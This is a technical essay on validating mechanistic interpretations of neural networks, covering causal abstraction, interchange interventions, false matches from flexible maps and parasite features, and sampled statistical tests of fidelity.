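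A perfect score also doesn't show whether the network has computed the variable yet. The same researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm's variables were whether the sentences contained a negation and whether the first word implied the second. The search found both in layer 9 with 100% accuracy. But a second search split the directions for the implication into one part for each word, with up to 98% accuracy. The layer apparently stored the two words, a "data structure" from which later layers could work out the implication.

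Here the abstraction map has to compute whether one word implies the other, much as the relation for the string-storing parity machine had to count the ones itself. In the networks that compared pairs of objects, an attempt to recover the first object's identity from the equality directions scored only 51%, which suggests that those networks had already computed the comparison.

### Comparison with simulation

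Causal abstraction and simulation have closely related conditions. In the deterministic case, they compare as follows:

| | Simulation relation | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The relation pairs the start states | τ translates the inputs |
| Step | A step from paired states leads to paired states | After each permitted intervention, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's |
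| Output | Paired states show the same output | The output is among the variables that τ translates |
| States covered | States the network reaches on its own | These states and those that interventions produce |

Suppose the algorithm has a set of variables for every layer of the network. If we only supply inputs, causal abstraction requires τ to send each ordinary run of the network to the matching run of the algorithm. This makes τ a simulation relation on the states the network reaches. Now suppose we may also set a whole layer to any value v that τ can translate. Writing N and A for the next step of the network and the algorithm, we get

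τ(N(v)) = A(τ(v)),

which is the step condition without an invariant to restrict v. Exact causal abstraction with these interventions therefore implies simulation, but simulation does not imply causal abstraction.

Interchange interventions cover fewer states. Each part of the changed state comes from a real run, but the parts may never occur together without an intervention, so the swap can break an invariant that connects them. The parity network with two equal numbers, h and g, passed the simulation test based on h, although only g affected the output. Swapping h alone changes the algorithm's answer but not the network's, so the network fails the interchange test.

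The test can also fail when the swapped neurons do affect the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers as

½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)].

Suppose the intended algorithm computes a bit recording whether x₁ ≥ x₂, then uses it to choose which input to return. We can read the bit from the first two neurons, because the second neuron is zero exactly when x₁ ≥ x₂. The bit and the output are correct on every ordinary run, so the simulation conditions hold.

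With (2, 5) as the base and (9, 1) as the source, the algorithm uses the source's bit and returns the first base input, 2. In the network, the first two neurons become 8 and 0, the third stays at 7, and the output is 7.5. The network's output depends on the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its sign. An algorithm that stores |x₁ − x₂|, adds both inputs and halves the total also gives 7.5, so it passes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present the version with the bit as an exact abstraction, but this calculation shows that the match can fail when an intervention gives the neurons values that the base inputs would not produce.

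In ordinary use, the network never combines a difference of 8 with the inputs 2 and 5. This is a good reason to disregard its response to that combination if we only want correct outputs, which the simulation already guarantees. It is a weaker reason if we want to know how the network computes them, though strange activations can also cause failures that reveal little about the method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* deals with this problem.

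A network can also pass the interchange test and fail simulation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy ignores all of the algorithm's variables except its output. Suppose an algorithm returns the latest input bit and also tracks the parity of the ones, which it never uses. Suppose also that a network returns the latest bit correctly, and we assign the parity to a neuron that is always 0. Swapping the parity changes neither the algorithm's output nor the network's, so the accuracy is 100%. But no map can recover the parity from a constant, so the simulation fails. Exact causal abstraction fails too, because τ has to translate every variable of the algorithm.

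Unlike a simulation proof, the interchange score also involves no induction over steps, because it measures only whole runs on the tested pairs. A high score can support a proposed map, but a guarantee for other inputs still requires proving the step condition.

### Commuting diagrams

Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda*, proposes a general theory of abstraction for computations, with neural networks as a main application. Jenner describes a computation by its memory states and a function, step, that moves from one state to the next. An abstraction is a function f on memory states for which there is an abstract step, step′, with

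f(step(m)) = step′(f(m))

for every memory state m. Mathematicians say that such a diagram "commutes", because both routes lead to the same place. In the language of refinement, f is a simulation relation that happens to be a function.

Jenner notes that useless abstractions can satisfy this equation. An abstraction can keep the entire memory state, map every state to a single point, or let f run the rest of the computation and return the final output, in which case step′ does nothing. Jenner suggests requiring abstractions to be as small as possible while still predicting the aspects of the output that matter. This excludes the first two abstractions but not the third, which is small and predicts the output perfectly. Jenner accepts that further criteria may be needed to make abstractions reflect a computation's internal structure.

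The agenda leaves open how to handle approximate matches and how to let several steps correspond to one abstract step. Simulation theory partly answers the first question with tolerances and the second with Lynch and Vaandrager's rule that a step may match a sequence of steps or none. One commenter objected that useful abstractions are almost always inexact, so a theory of exact diagrams probably leaves out most of the work. Jenner agreed that practical abstractions would be inexact, but expected many of the difficulties, such as finding abstractions efficiently, to arise in the exact case too.

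Jenner studies internal structure on the hypothesis that approximating it is the most tractable way to robustly approximate a complicated computation's behaviour. A related conjecture is that any short proof that two circuits always give the same output essentially works by showing that their structures are similar. Jenner offers little evidence for the hypothesis and would not be surprised if the conjecture were false in general, but guesses that the conjecture often holds for circuits people meet in practice. If so, finding a good abstraction map would also help prove facts about behaviour.

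Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, use category theory, the mathematics of composing processes, to bring several definitions under one equation. The equation applies to queries such as "what is the output for this input if we set this variable to this value?" It requires that answering a query in the low-level model and then translating the answer give the same result as translating first and then answering the corresponding query in the high-level model. Different choices of queries give constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and the version with rotated coordinates.

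Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which the equation must hold separately for each of the algorithm's rules and the part of the network that implements it. In the addition example, one would check the rule that computes the carry separately from the rule that uses it. This is close to a step condition for each variable, and a proof could establish these conditions one at a time. They work out when a constructive abstraction has this stronger property, but leave open how often typical examples have it.

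## When a flexible map makes any algorithm fit

A high interchange score may mean that the network represents the algorithm's variables, or that the alignment search has found a map that produces the right outputs by itself. A rotation has fairly little freedom to do this, but a non-linear map, which some encodings require, can implement the whole algorithm.

### A map that contains the answers

In July 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved a theorem about maps that may apply any invertible change of coordinates to each layer. Take any network and any algorithm for the same task. Some map of this kind gives a perfect interchange score, provided that:

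- there are only countably many possible inputs, as with text and digital images;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the correct output for every input.

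The proof constructs the map in two stages, which we can follow on the addition example with 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source. The first stage handles activations that occur in ordinary runs. There are countably many of these but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every input its own code number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input. To read the carry from its coordinate, we look up which input has that code and check whether that input's unit digits produce a carry.

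The second stage deals with swaps. Swapping the carry coordinate puts the carry code from 18 + 11 next to the other codes from 27 + 64. No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm returns 81 for it. By the third condition, the network has activations that lead to 81, and there are uncountably many of them, so we can pick some that the map hasn't used yet. Converting the mixed codes back into activations then makes the network return 81. Doing the same for every swap gives a perfect score, even if the network never computes a carry.

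Such a map is essentially a table of the algorithm's answers. It resembles the simulation relation that exists for every correct deterministic system. The theorem shows that interventions, which were meant to rule out such relations, can't do so unless something else limits the map. The match also provides no new assurance about the outputs, because the last condition already assumes that they are correct.

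The second condition may fail in some networks because a ReLU layer can erase differences between inputs. The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, and found no collisions among 1.28 million samples in the small networks used in its experiments. The proof also relies on real numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a search can find such maps in practice.

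### Random networks that pass

The experiments used reversible neural networks as maps, because these are flexible and easy to invert. One task was to compare two pairs of objects, as in the tests by Geiger and colleagues. The two successful algorithms scored substantially lower in the third layer with rotations, but almost perfectly in every layer with non-linear maps. Even a network with random weights reached more than 80%.

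The third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggest that the non-linear map was too small to find a match, since the activations seem to contain the object's identity. If so, this algorithm failed the test partly because the maps in the search were too limited.

In a second task, language models from the Pythia family predicted the name of the person who receives an object. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm computes one bit, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and uses it to choose the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. These models don't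 satisfy the theorem's last condition, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and during training their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy. These results do not establish that the model encodes the bit linearly. The paper states that this intuition cannot be justified formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. The non-linear representation dilemma is that the test accepts any algorithm if the map has no limit, but any limit is an assumption about how networks encode variables and may exclude variables that the network really uses.

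### Joining two unrelated directions

Linear maps can also produce false matches, as Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature combines two directions in a network's activations. The discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. Moving the activations along the steering direction changes the output. The network itself need not connect the two directions.

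The paper introduces the idea with a language model that has an added idle neuron, g. Its value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman, and no later part of the model uses it. To put numbers on the example, suppose the model chooses the verb using another direction, s, and outputs "is" when s is negative and "are" when s is positive. Every sentence has a singular subject and s = −0.5. The candidate algorithm absurdly uses a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman.

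Now rotate these two coordinates by 45°. Apart from a scale factor, the new coordinates are u = s + g and v = s − g. We assign the algorithm's gender variable to u and swap it, with a sentence about a man as the base and one about a woman as the source. The base has u = −1.5 and v = 0.5, and the source has u = 0.5. After the swap, both u and v are 0.5, which means that s = 0.5 and g = 0:

| Activations | g | s | Verb |
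|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after swapping u | 0 | 0.5 | are |
| Base after swapping g alone | 1 | −0.5 | is |

The output changes as the algorithm predicts, even though gender doesn't affect verbs in this model, because the rotation has converted a difference in g into a change in s. Swapping g alone would have shown that the neuron is idle, just as it showed that the number h is idle in the parity network.

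To see when such a construction is possible, suppose the two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero along the discriminative direction, each more than a distance D away. Suppose also that the output is settled once the activations are more than S from zero along the steering direction. Let k be how far a swap moves the activations along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. A general linear map can stretch distances, so we can choose k, subject to two limits.

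If base and source belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2D. The swap has to carry even the most extreme activations, at a distance m from zero, past the threshold on the other side. This works if 2Dk is at least m + S. If base and source belong to the same class, they may still differ by up to some amount w, and the swap must not change the output. This works if kw is less than q, the smallest distance between any activation and a threshold. A suitable k therefore exists whenever

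(m + S)/(2D) < q/w.

The two directions must not be parallel, but they may be perpendicular and concern unrelated properties. A rotation can't stretch distances, so it needs stricter conditions, including D > m + S. The idle neuron meets that condition easily, since D is about 1, m is 0.5 and S is 0.

The theorem needs a condition it does not state, that the network already gives the algorithm's output. For inputs of the same class, the proof shows only that the swap leaves the network's output unchanged, and without this condition that output can be wrong. In the example, a swap between two sentences about women leaves the verb as "is", where the algorithm requires "are".

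### Verbs that follow gender, and a carry that isn't needed

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real models. Their maps rotate the activations and then apply another linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations.

In Pythia-1B, maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb, then tested on 50 other pairs. When both subjects had the same gender, the verb was meant to stay the same. The maps had a strong effect on the verb across many layers, while rotations alone were less consistent. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations worked just as well, and in the best layer they raised the odds of the intended verb about 13-fold. No linguist would propose this algorithm, so the result is harmless, but it shows how easily the search finds a match between an algorithm and a network.

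The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case because a researcher might reasonably expect to find it. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to locate a carry in it. With the slightly more flexible maps, swapping the supposed carry changed the answer by 10, as intended, in at least 96.6% of held-out tests.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model uses these two coordinates by removing them from the activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. Nearly half of all pairs of unit digits produce a carry, so we would expect far more mistakes if the original two coordinates held the model's only copy of the carry.

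In a variation on the experiment, the same difference between inputs with and without a carry could be made to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, again with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 3 to the answer when the unit digits produce a carry, so this match is not evidence that the model computes a carry. The model may still compute one somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

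As a geometric diagnostic, the authors also moved the activations to points all over the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both the gender and the carry task, the two classes of input were separated along one diagonal and the two kinds of output along the other, and the unmodified inputs all lay in a region where the output didn't change. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects lay in the region that leads to singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that leads to plural verbs, so a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

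This is a useful warning sign, but it can't settle every case. Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions operate independently inside a network. They offer two tests, either of which should usually be enough to show independence: the properties are unrelated in the data, or moving along one direction doesn't shift the threshold along the other. Directions that fail both tests may still be independent.

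### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues had described a closely related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), using the same task of working out who receives an object. Swapping a single direction in one layer of a language model reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, swapping the entire layer increased that preference by 8%. This is strange, because the larger swap includes everything the smaller one replaces.

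Their explanation divides the direction into two parts. One varies between types of sentence, but the layer's output weights don't pass it on. The other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it hardly varies in ordinary runs. Swapping the combined direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second. Swapping the whole layer leaves the dormant part at its usual value, so it has little effect. The same illusion occurred when they swapped 100 directions together.

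Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Atticus Geiger is also an author of the paper they were answering. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argued that a direction that genuinely stores a variable need not line up with the directions that later layers read. It will often have a component that those layers ignore, so finding one does not prove an illusion.

This seems right, so we need another way to identify false matches. Comparing the effect of swapping one direction with that of swapping the whole layer is not fully reliable either. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that swapping a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated as genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at the same place. Measuring how far the activations move doesn't help, because swapping one direction never moves them further than swapping all directions.

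Sutter and colleagues consider a match false when it joins causally unrelated directions, whether or not later layers ignore one of them. They regard the illusions as a special case of parasite features. The disagreement is partly about what the test should establish. Intervening along a combined direction does control the output, which is enough for steering the model. Showing that a network follows an intended algorithm also requires that the variable affect the output in ordinary runs.

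### Several explanations of the same network

Even simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a program could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

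Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they serve the same purpose at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They found such conflicts at every stage:

- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error;
- a single circuit had several valid interpretations;
- both of the candidate algorithms they tested achieved perfect interchange accuracy;
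- each algorithm did so in several places.

The maps in the interchange tests only selected groups of neurons, so excessive flexibility can't be the explanation. XOR has four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, which is very little evidence for choosing between algorithms. Tasks with more inputs probably rule out more algorithms, though the theorem shows that more inputs alone don't help if the map is unrestricted.

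Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic position, on which an explanation only has to let us predict or control the network. Similarly, a refinement proof needs just one valid simulation relation. If others exist, the proof's conclusion about the outputs is no weaker, but there is less support for the claim that the network uses one particular algorithm.

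Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, each outcome should be about equally likely, and the score is 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

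This measure separated the sorting networks from the counting ones. Sun and Toneva also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of choosing the right name. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. These scores fit earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But the test was not entirely independent of those studies, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits from them to decide which parts of the models they could safely change.

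One could use the procedure to compare a trained network with a reference network built to run the intended algorithm. This would avoid searching for a map between the trained network and the algorithm, but the choice of maps would still matter. Under Sun and Toneva's definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. If we permit every map, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, so the comparison is uninformative. Their practical measure avoids this by comparing activations only through linear transformations.

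### Restricting and testing the map

Allowing only linear maps or only rotations prevents the worst false fits. Linear maps did not fit the algorithm to the randomly initialised Pythia models, and rotations could not produce the false carry in Llama. But the gender experiment in GPT-2 Medium shows that rotations do not always prevent a false fit, and a strict limit would miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. The restriction makes most sense when there is independent evidence that the network encodes the variable linearly.

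Another proposal is to permit complex maps but penalise their complexity. The same issue arose earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of reading it from the network. Researchers proposed measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they never settled the question.

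A map's complexity is somewhat informative. For the largest Pythia model in the experiments, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, as the model learned the task. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy should justify how much complexity. Penalizing complexity also does little to rule out parasite features. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the map for the false gender feature was exactly the same type as the map for genuine subject-verb agreement.

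Requiring the map to work on new inputs is a better defence against lookup tables, if the new inputs are different enough. The random Pythia models had passed on sentences absent from the training data, but those sentences used names that were in it. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

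Parasite features can pass this test too. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences about either food or entertainment. A map made the topic, instead of the adjectives, control whether the model answered "positive" or "negative". On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. The model's discriminative and steering directions both apply to new words, so the false connection between them does too.

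One can also fix the map before looking at the results, as a programmer does in an ordinary refinement proof. The theorem then no longer applies, because it only establishes that some suitable map exists. For a trained network, it is hard to know which map to fix. Developers who control the training can choose one in advance and train the network to satisfy it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* does this with a small network, using a method that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researchers assigned an algorithm's variables to particular neurons, swapped those neurons' values during training, and adjusted the network's weights until the outputs matched the algorithm's. The map can then no longer be adjusted to fit the network, although someone still has to check that the trained network uses those neurons in ordinary runs.

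That check requires showing that the supposed variable is necessary as well as sufficient. Removing it should damage the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the false carry in Llama failed this test. But a small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The test also works only if the network can do the task, so it was no use for the gender experiment.

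A large drop can also mislead. In the model with the idle neuron, removing both g and s would erase the information the model uses to choose the verb, so the false gender variable would appear necessary, even though removing g alone would change nothing. The check therefore has to target the discriminative direction separately from the steering direction.

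## Checking the match on sampled inputs

Once researchers have chosen an algorithm and an abstraction map, the easiest way to check the match is to run the network on randomly drawn inputs and count the disagreements. The count can support a guarantee of the form "on inputs drawn from the distribution D, the match fails at most a fraction ε of the time". This guarantee limits how often the network strays from the algorithm, but a single failure can be of any size. A distance tolerance, like those in approximate simulation, would limit the size instead.

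Because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, the guarantee also needs a confidence level. At 95% confidence, the calculated bound is too low for at most 5% of samples.

### Four tests for each step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, use guarantees of this form to define when an account of a network is valid. They divide the network into k components, usually layers or blocks, and the algorithm into k steps. For each component i, an abstraction function αᵢ translates the activations after that component into the algorithm's values, and a concretization function γᵢ translates such values back into activations.

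Both functions come from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977. For example, an analyser might replace every number in a program with its sign. Abstraction sends 7 to "positive", and concretization sends "positive" to the set of all positive numbers. Since a positive number times a negative one is always negative, the analyser can follow signs through the program without trying every number. Its conclusions hold for every run because the concretization includes every number that the sign could stand for. Palumbo and colleagues' version lacks this guarantee because γᵢ returns just one representative set of activations and the match may fail on some inputs.

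Write nᵢ(x) for the network's activations after component i on input x, aᵢ(x) for the algorithm's values after step i, and Aᵢ for step i itself. The account is ε-accurate if each of these four conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms, holds for every i with probability at least 1 − ε:

1. Prefix equivalence: αᵢ(nᵢ(x)) = aᵢ(x).
2. Component equivalence: αᵢ(nᵢ(x)) = Aᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(nᵢ₋₁(x))).
3. Prefix replaceability: the network's final output stays the same if we replace its activations after component i with γᵢ(aᵢ(x)).
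4. Component replaceability: the final output stays the same if we replace those activations with γᵢ(Aᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(nᵢ₋₁(x)))).

Component equivalence is the step condition, except that it only has to hold on most inputs. Prefix equivalence corresponds to the conclusion of the induction in an exact proof.

For example, suppose a network adds 27 and 64, but its first component misses the carry, so it answers 81. Prefix equivalence fails for both components, because the algorithm has a carry after its first step and 91 after its second. Component equivalence fails only for the first component, because the algorithm's second step also returns 81 when given the network's mistaken "no carry".

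Unlike interchange accuracy, the two equivalence tests compare intermediate values directly, so they reject the network whose supposed parity neuron is always 0. But all four tests can accept a map that reads the wrong part of the network. In the network with two equal numbers, h and g, if α reads h and γ writes the parity into both h and g, every test succeeds on every input, although h has no effect on the output.

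A flexible α causes the same trouble as before. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that stores 1/x where the proposed algorithm stores x. If α may compute reciprocals, the algorithm passes the check. If α has to be linear, the match can't be perfect once there are more than four possible inputs.

### How failure rates add up

Suppose component equivalence fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs for each of the k components. Take an input on which it holds for all of them. By the same induction as in an exact proof, the network and the algorithm agree all the way to the output. So the overall match can fail only on inputs where at least one component fails. The probability that at least one of k events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives

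total failure rate ≤ kε.

If twenty components each fail 1% of the time, the total failure rate can therefore be as high as 20%. With a hundred components, it can reach 100%, so there is no guarantee. If the failures were independent, the totals would be about 18% and 63%, but nothing ensures independence.

This bound contains no Lipschitz constant because two discrete values either agree or don't, so there is no small error to amplify. For the replaceability tests, Palumbo and colleagues could derive a similar bound only under strong assumptions, including that every network component is invertible.

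The confidence levels also need adjusting when there are many bounds. If each of 20 bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 100%. Cutting each chance to 0.25% restores 95% confidence in all 20 together. If no failures turn up, reaching the same bounds then takes about twice as many samples.

Someone who only wants to bound output errors can avoid the factor k by comparing the network's outputs directly with the algorithm's on the same samples. Sampling removes one of the main advantages of step-by-step reasoning. The exact parity proof covered strings of every length, but a failure rate measured on short strings doesn't carry over to longer ones, which may lead the network into states that were rare in the sample. The component tests still help locate errors and support claims about the network's method.

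### A network that checks logical formulas

Palumbo and colleagues applied their tests to a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. In this problem, a formula is a list of clauses such as "x₀ is true or x₂ is false", and the task is to decide whether some choice of truth values satisfies them all. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

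They describe the network's algorithm in three steps. The first block parses the text into clauses. The second block then tries out truth assignments, of which there are 32 for five variables. It does this with 34 neurons, each responding to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

For the first block, α compares the activations at each clause with a typical pattern for every possible clause and picks the closest. For the 34 neurons, α counts a neuron as on if its activation exceeds 0.5. Palumbo and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict when it is on. They report these failure rates, each of which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

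| Component | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluating assignments | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Output | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The 0.004% for parsing represents zero mismatches among 80,000 test formulas. This count treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, which is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference. But the result depends heavily on this choice. If the order also has to match, the failure rate is 84.9%.

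The 18.2% failure rate is high partly because all 34 neurons have to match at once. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron is on whenever at least one assignment from a fixed list satisfies the formula. Its failure rate was higher for the neurons, at 30.9%, but lower for the network's output, at 0.29% instead of 1.3%. Someone who tested only the outputs would therefore have chosen the description that matched the neurons less well.

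The replaceability results also depend on γ assigning a high activation. When a neuron is on in the algorithm, γ sets its activation to 2, although α counts anything above 0.5 as on. When γ also used 0.5, the replacement changed the output for about 25% of formulas. This seems to be because the network often adds up moderate activity from several neurons, which the "any neuron is active" rule leaves out.

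### What the component tests miss

To show why the prefix tests are necessary, Palumbo and colleagues introduced errors into their own account by giving each clause from the algorithm's parsing step a 1% chance of being replaced with a random clause. With ten clauses per formula, this affects nearly 10% of formulas.

The damage showed up in the component equivalence test for the parsing step, which had a failure rate of 9.4%. The failure rates for the two later steps stayed at 18.2% and 0.4%, because the component test starts each step from the network's own activations and so doesn't carry earlier mistakes forward. The failure rate for prefix equivalence at the output rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. The component test for the last step alone would not have revealed any problem.

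Adding up the component failure rates, by contrast, would have overstated the failure rate at the output. In the undamaged account, the three component rates add up to 18.6%, but the measured rate at the output is 1.3%. Most mistakes about individual neurons disappear in the last step, since one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". So the kε bound can be very loose, much like a product of Lipschitz constants.

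### Modular addition and the choice of rounding

The second case study is the network that learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113 using Fourier transforms. Nanda and colleagues had worked out its method in 2023. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into sines and cosines of the sum, and then picks the answer c that fits best. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original analysis included evidence similar to the two component tests but none similar to the prefix tests.

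All four tests produced no mismatches, which gives an upper bound of 0.0335% on the failure rate. That bound corresponds to about 8,900 test inputs. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so testing all of them would replace the statistical bound with an exact count of mismatches.

The perfect match depends on how the values were compared. The equivalence tests need discrete values, but sines and cosines are continuous. For the first step, Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to three decimal places. For the second, they treated two sets of values as equal if they had identical effects on the rest of the network and on the rest of the algorithm. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, they reported a failure rate of 100%. They conclude that the network's activations do not represent these sines and cosines exactly. The successful test is therefore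 little evidence about the second step beyond its effect on the answer. For continuous quantities, a tolerance stated as a distance would probably be more informative.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced an earlier sampled test, also called causal scrubbing. It uses no function like γ and takes all replacement activations from real runs. Suppose the hypothesis is that some part of a network only records whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. If the first number is 5, replacing that part's activations with those from another input that starts with 8 should do no harm. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis can take their activations from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, makes every kind of swap allowed under the hypothesis, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

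Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The most detailed hypothesis preserved 72% of the model's performance, where 0% is the result with shuffled labels. Redwood also studied "induction" in a two-layer language model, where the model continues a sequence by copying what followed the last occurrence of the current token. The usual simple explanation preserved only 35% of the performance, and a more complicated one preserved 86%.

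The score is an average over inputs, so it doesn't bound how often the match fails. Redwood Research also warns that the test can accept a hypothesis that is importantly wrong. For example, it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. A Redwood researcher who worked on the test later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research a few months later. The same researcher doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models.

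### Intervals that allow repeated looks

Interpretability research often relies on small samples. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) mentions the danger of cherry-picked examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a statistical remedy for tests that change a network's activations.

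The first requirement is to state what the test is estimating. Let X be an input drawn from D, and let I be an intervention drawn from a second distribution, Π. Let Y(X, I) be a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the network and its simplified description disagree after the intervention and 0 if they agree. The quantity to estimate is the expected score

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

and the fidelity of the description is 1 − θ.

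If we fix the number of samples n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the sample average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, n has to be about 18,400. This guarantee breaks down if the researcher looks at the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are good enough, because every look is another opportunity for a lucky result.

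Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain θ simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, however often one looks. One simple construction divides the permitted error among the looks, giving the n-th look a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ over infinitely many looks. The resulting intervals are wider. After 5,000 samples, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a single planned look.

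A second method is based on betting. For each candidate value m of the average, imagine a gambler who bets against m at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. We therefore reject m if the money grows that much, and the values that remain form the interval. This method works better when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples. In a test repeated 500 times, with results checked after every ten samples, the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

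### Handwritten digits and the name task

Asiaee's first experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplified description was a smaller network that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, so there was no intended algorithm to check against. In both networks, each test replaced the activations of randomly chosen neurons with the activations those neurons had on another image.

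When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best description had an estimated fidelity of 0.990, and 64 samples were enough to certify that the fidelity was at least 0.90. With a 50% chance, the fidelity of the same description was 0.689, and none of the descriptions that removed neurons could be certified at 0.90. Both tests used the same networks and images, and only Π changed. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states how they chose the interventions.

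The second experiment used GPT-2 Small and the task of working out who receives an object. Researchers had already identified a circuit of attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) for this task. Asiaee ran the model on a prompt altered to spoil its answer, restored the activations of the circuit's heads from the original prompt, and measured what fraction of the model's preference for the correct name came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 95.9% to 97.2% on average. Certifying an average of at least 95% took 357 samples for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit. This is good evidence that these heads have a large effect on the answer, but the experiment didn't test which algorithm they carry out.

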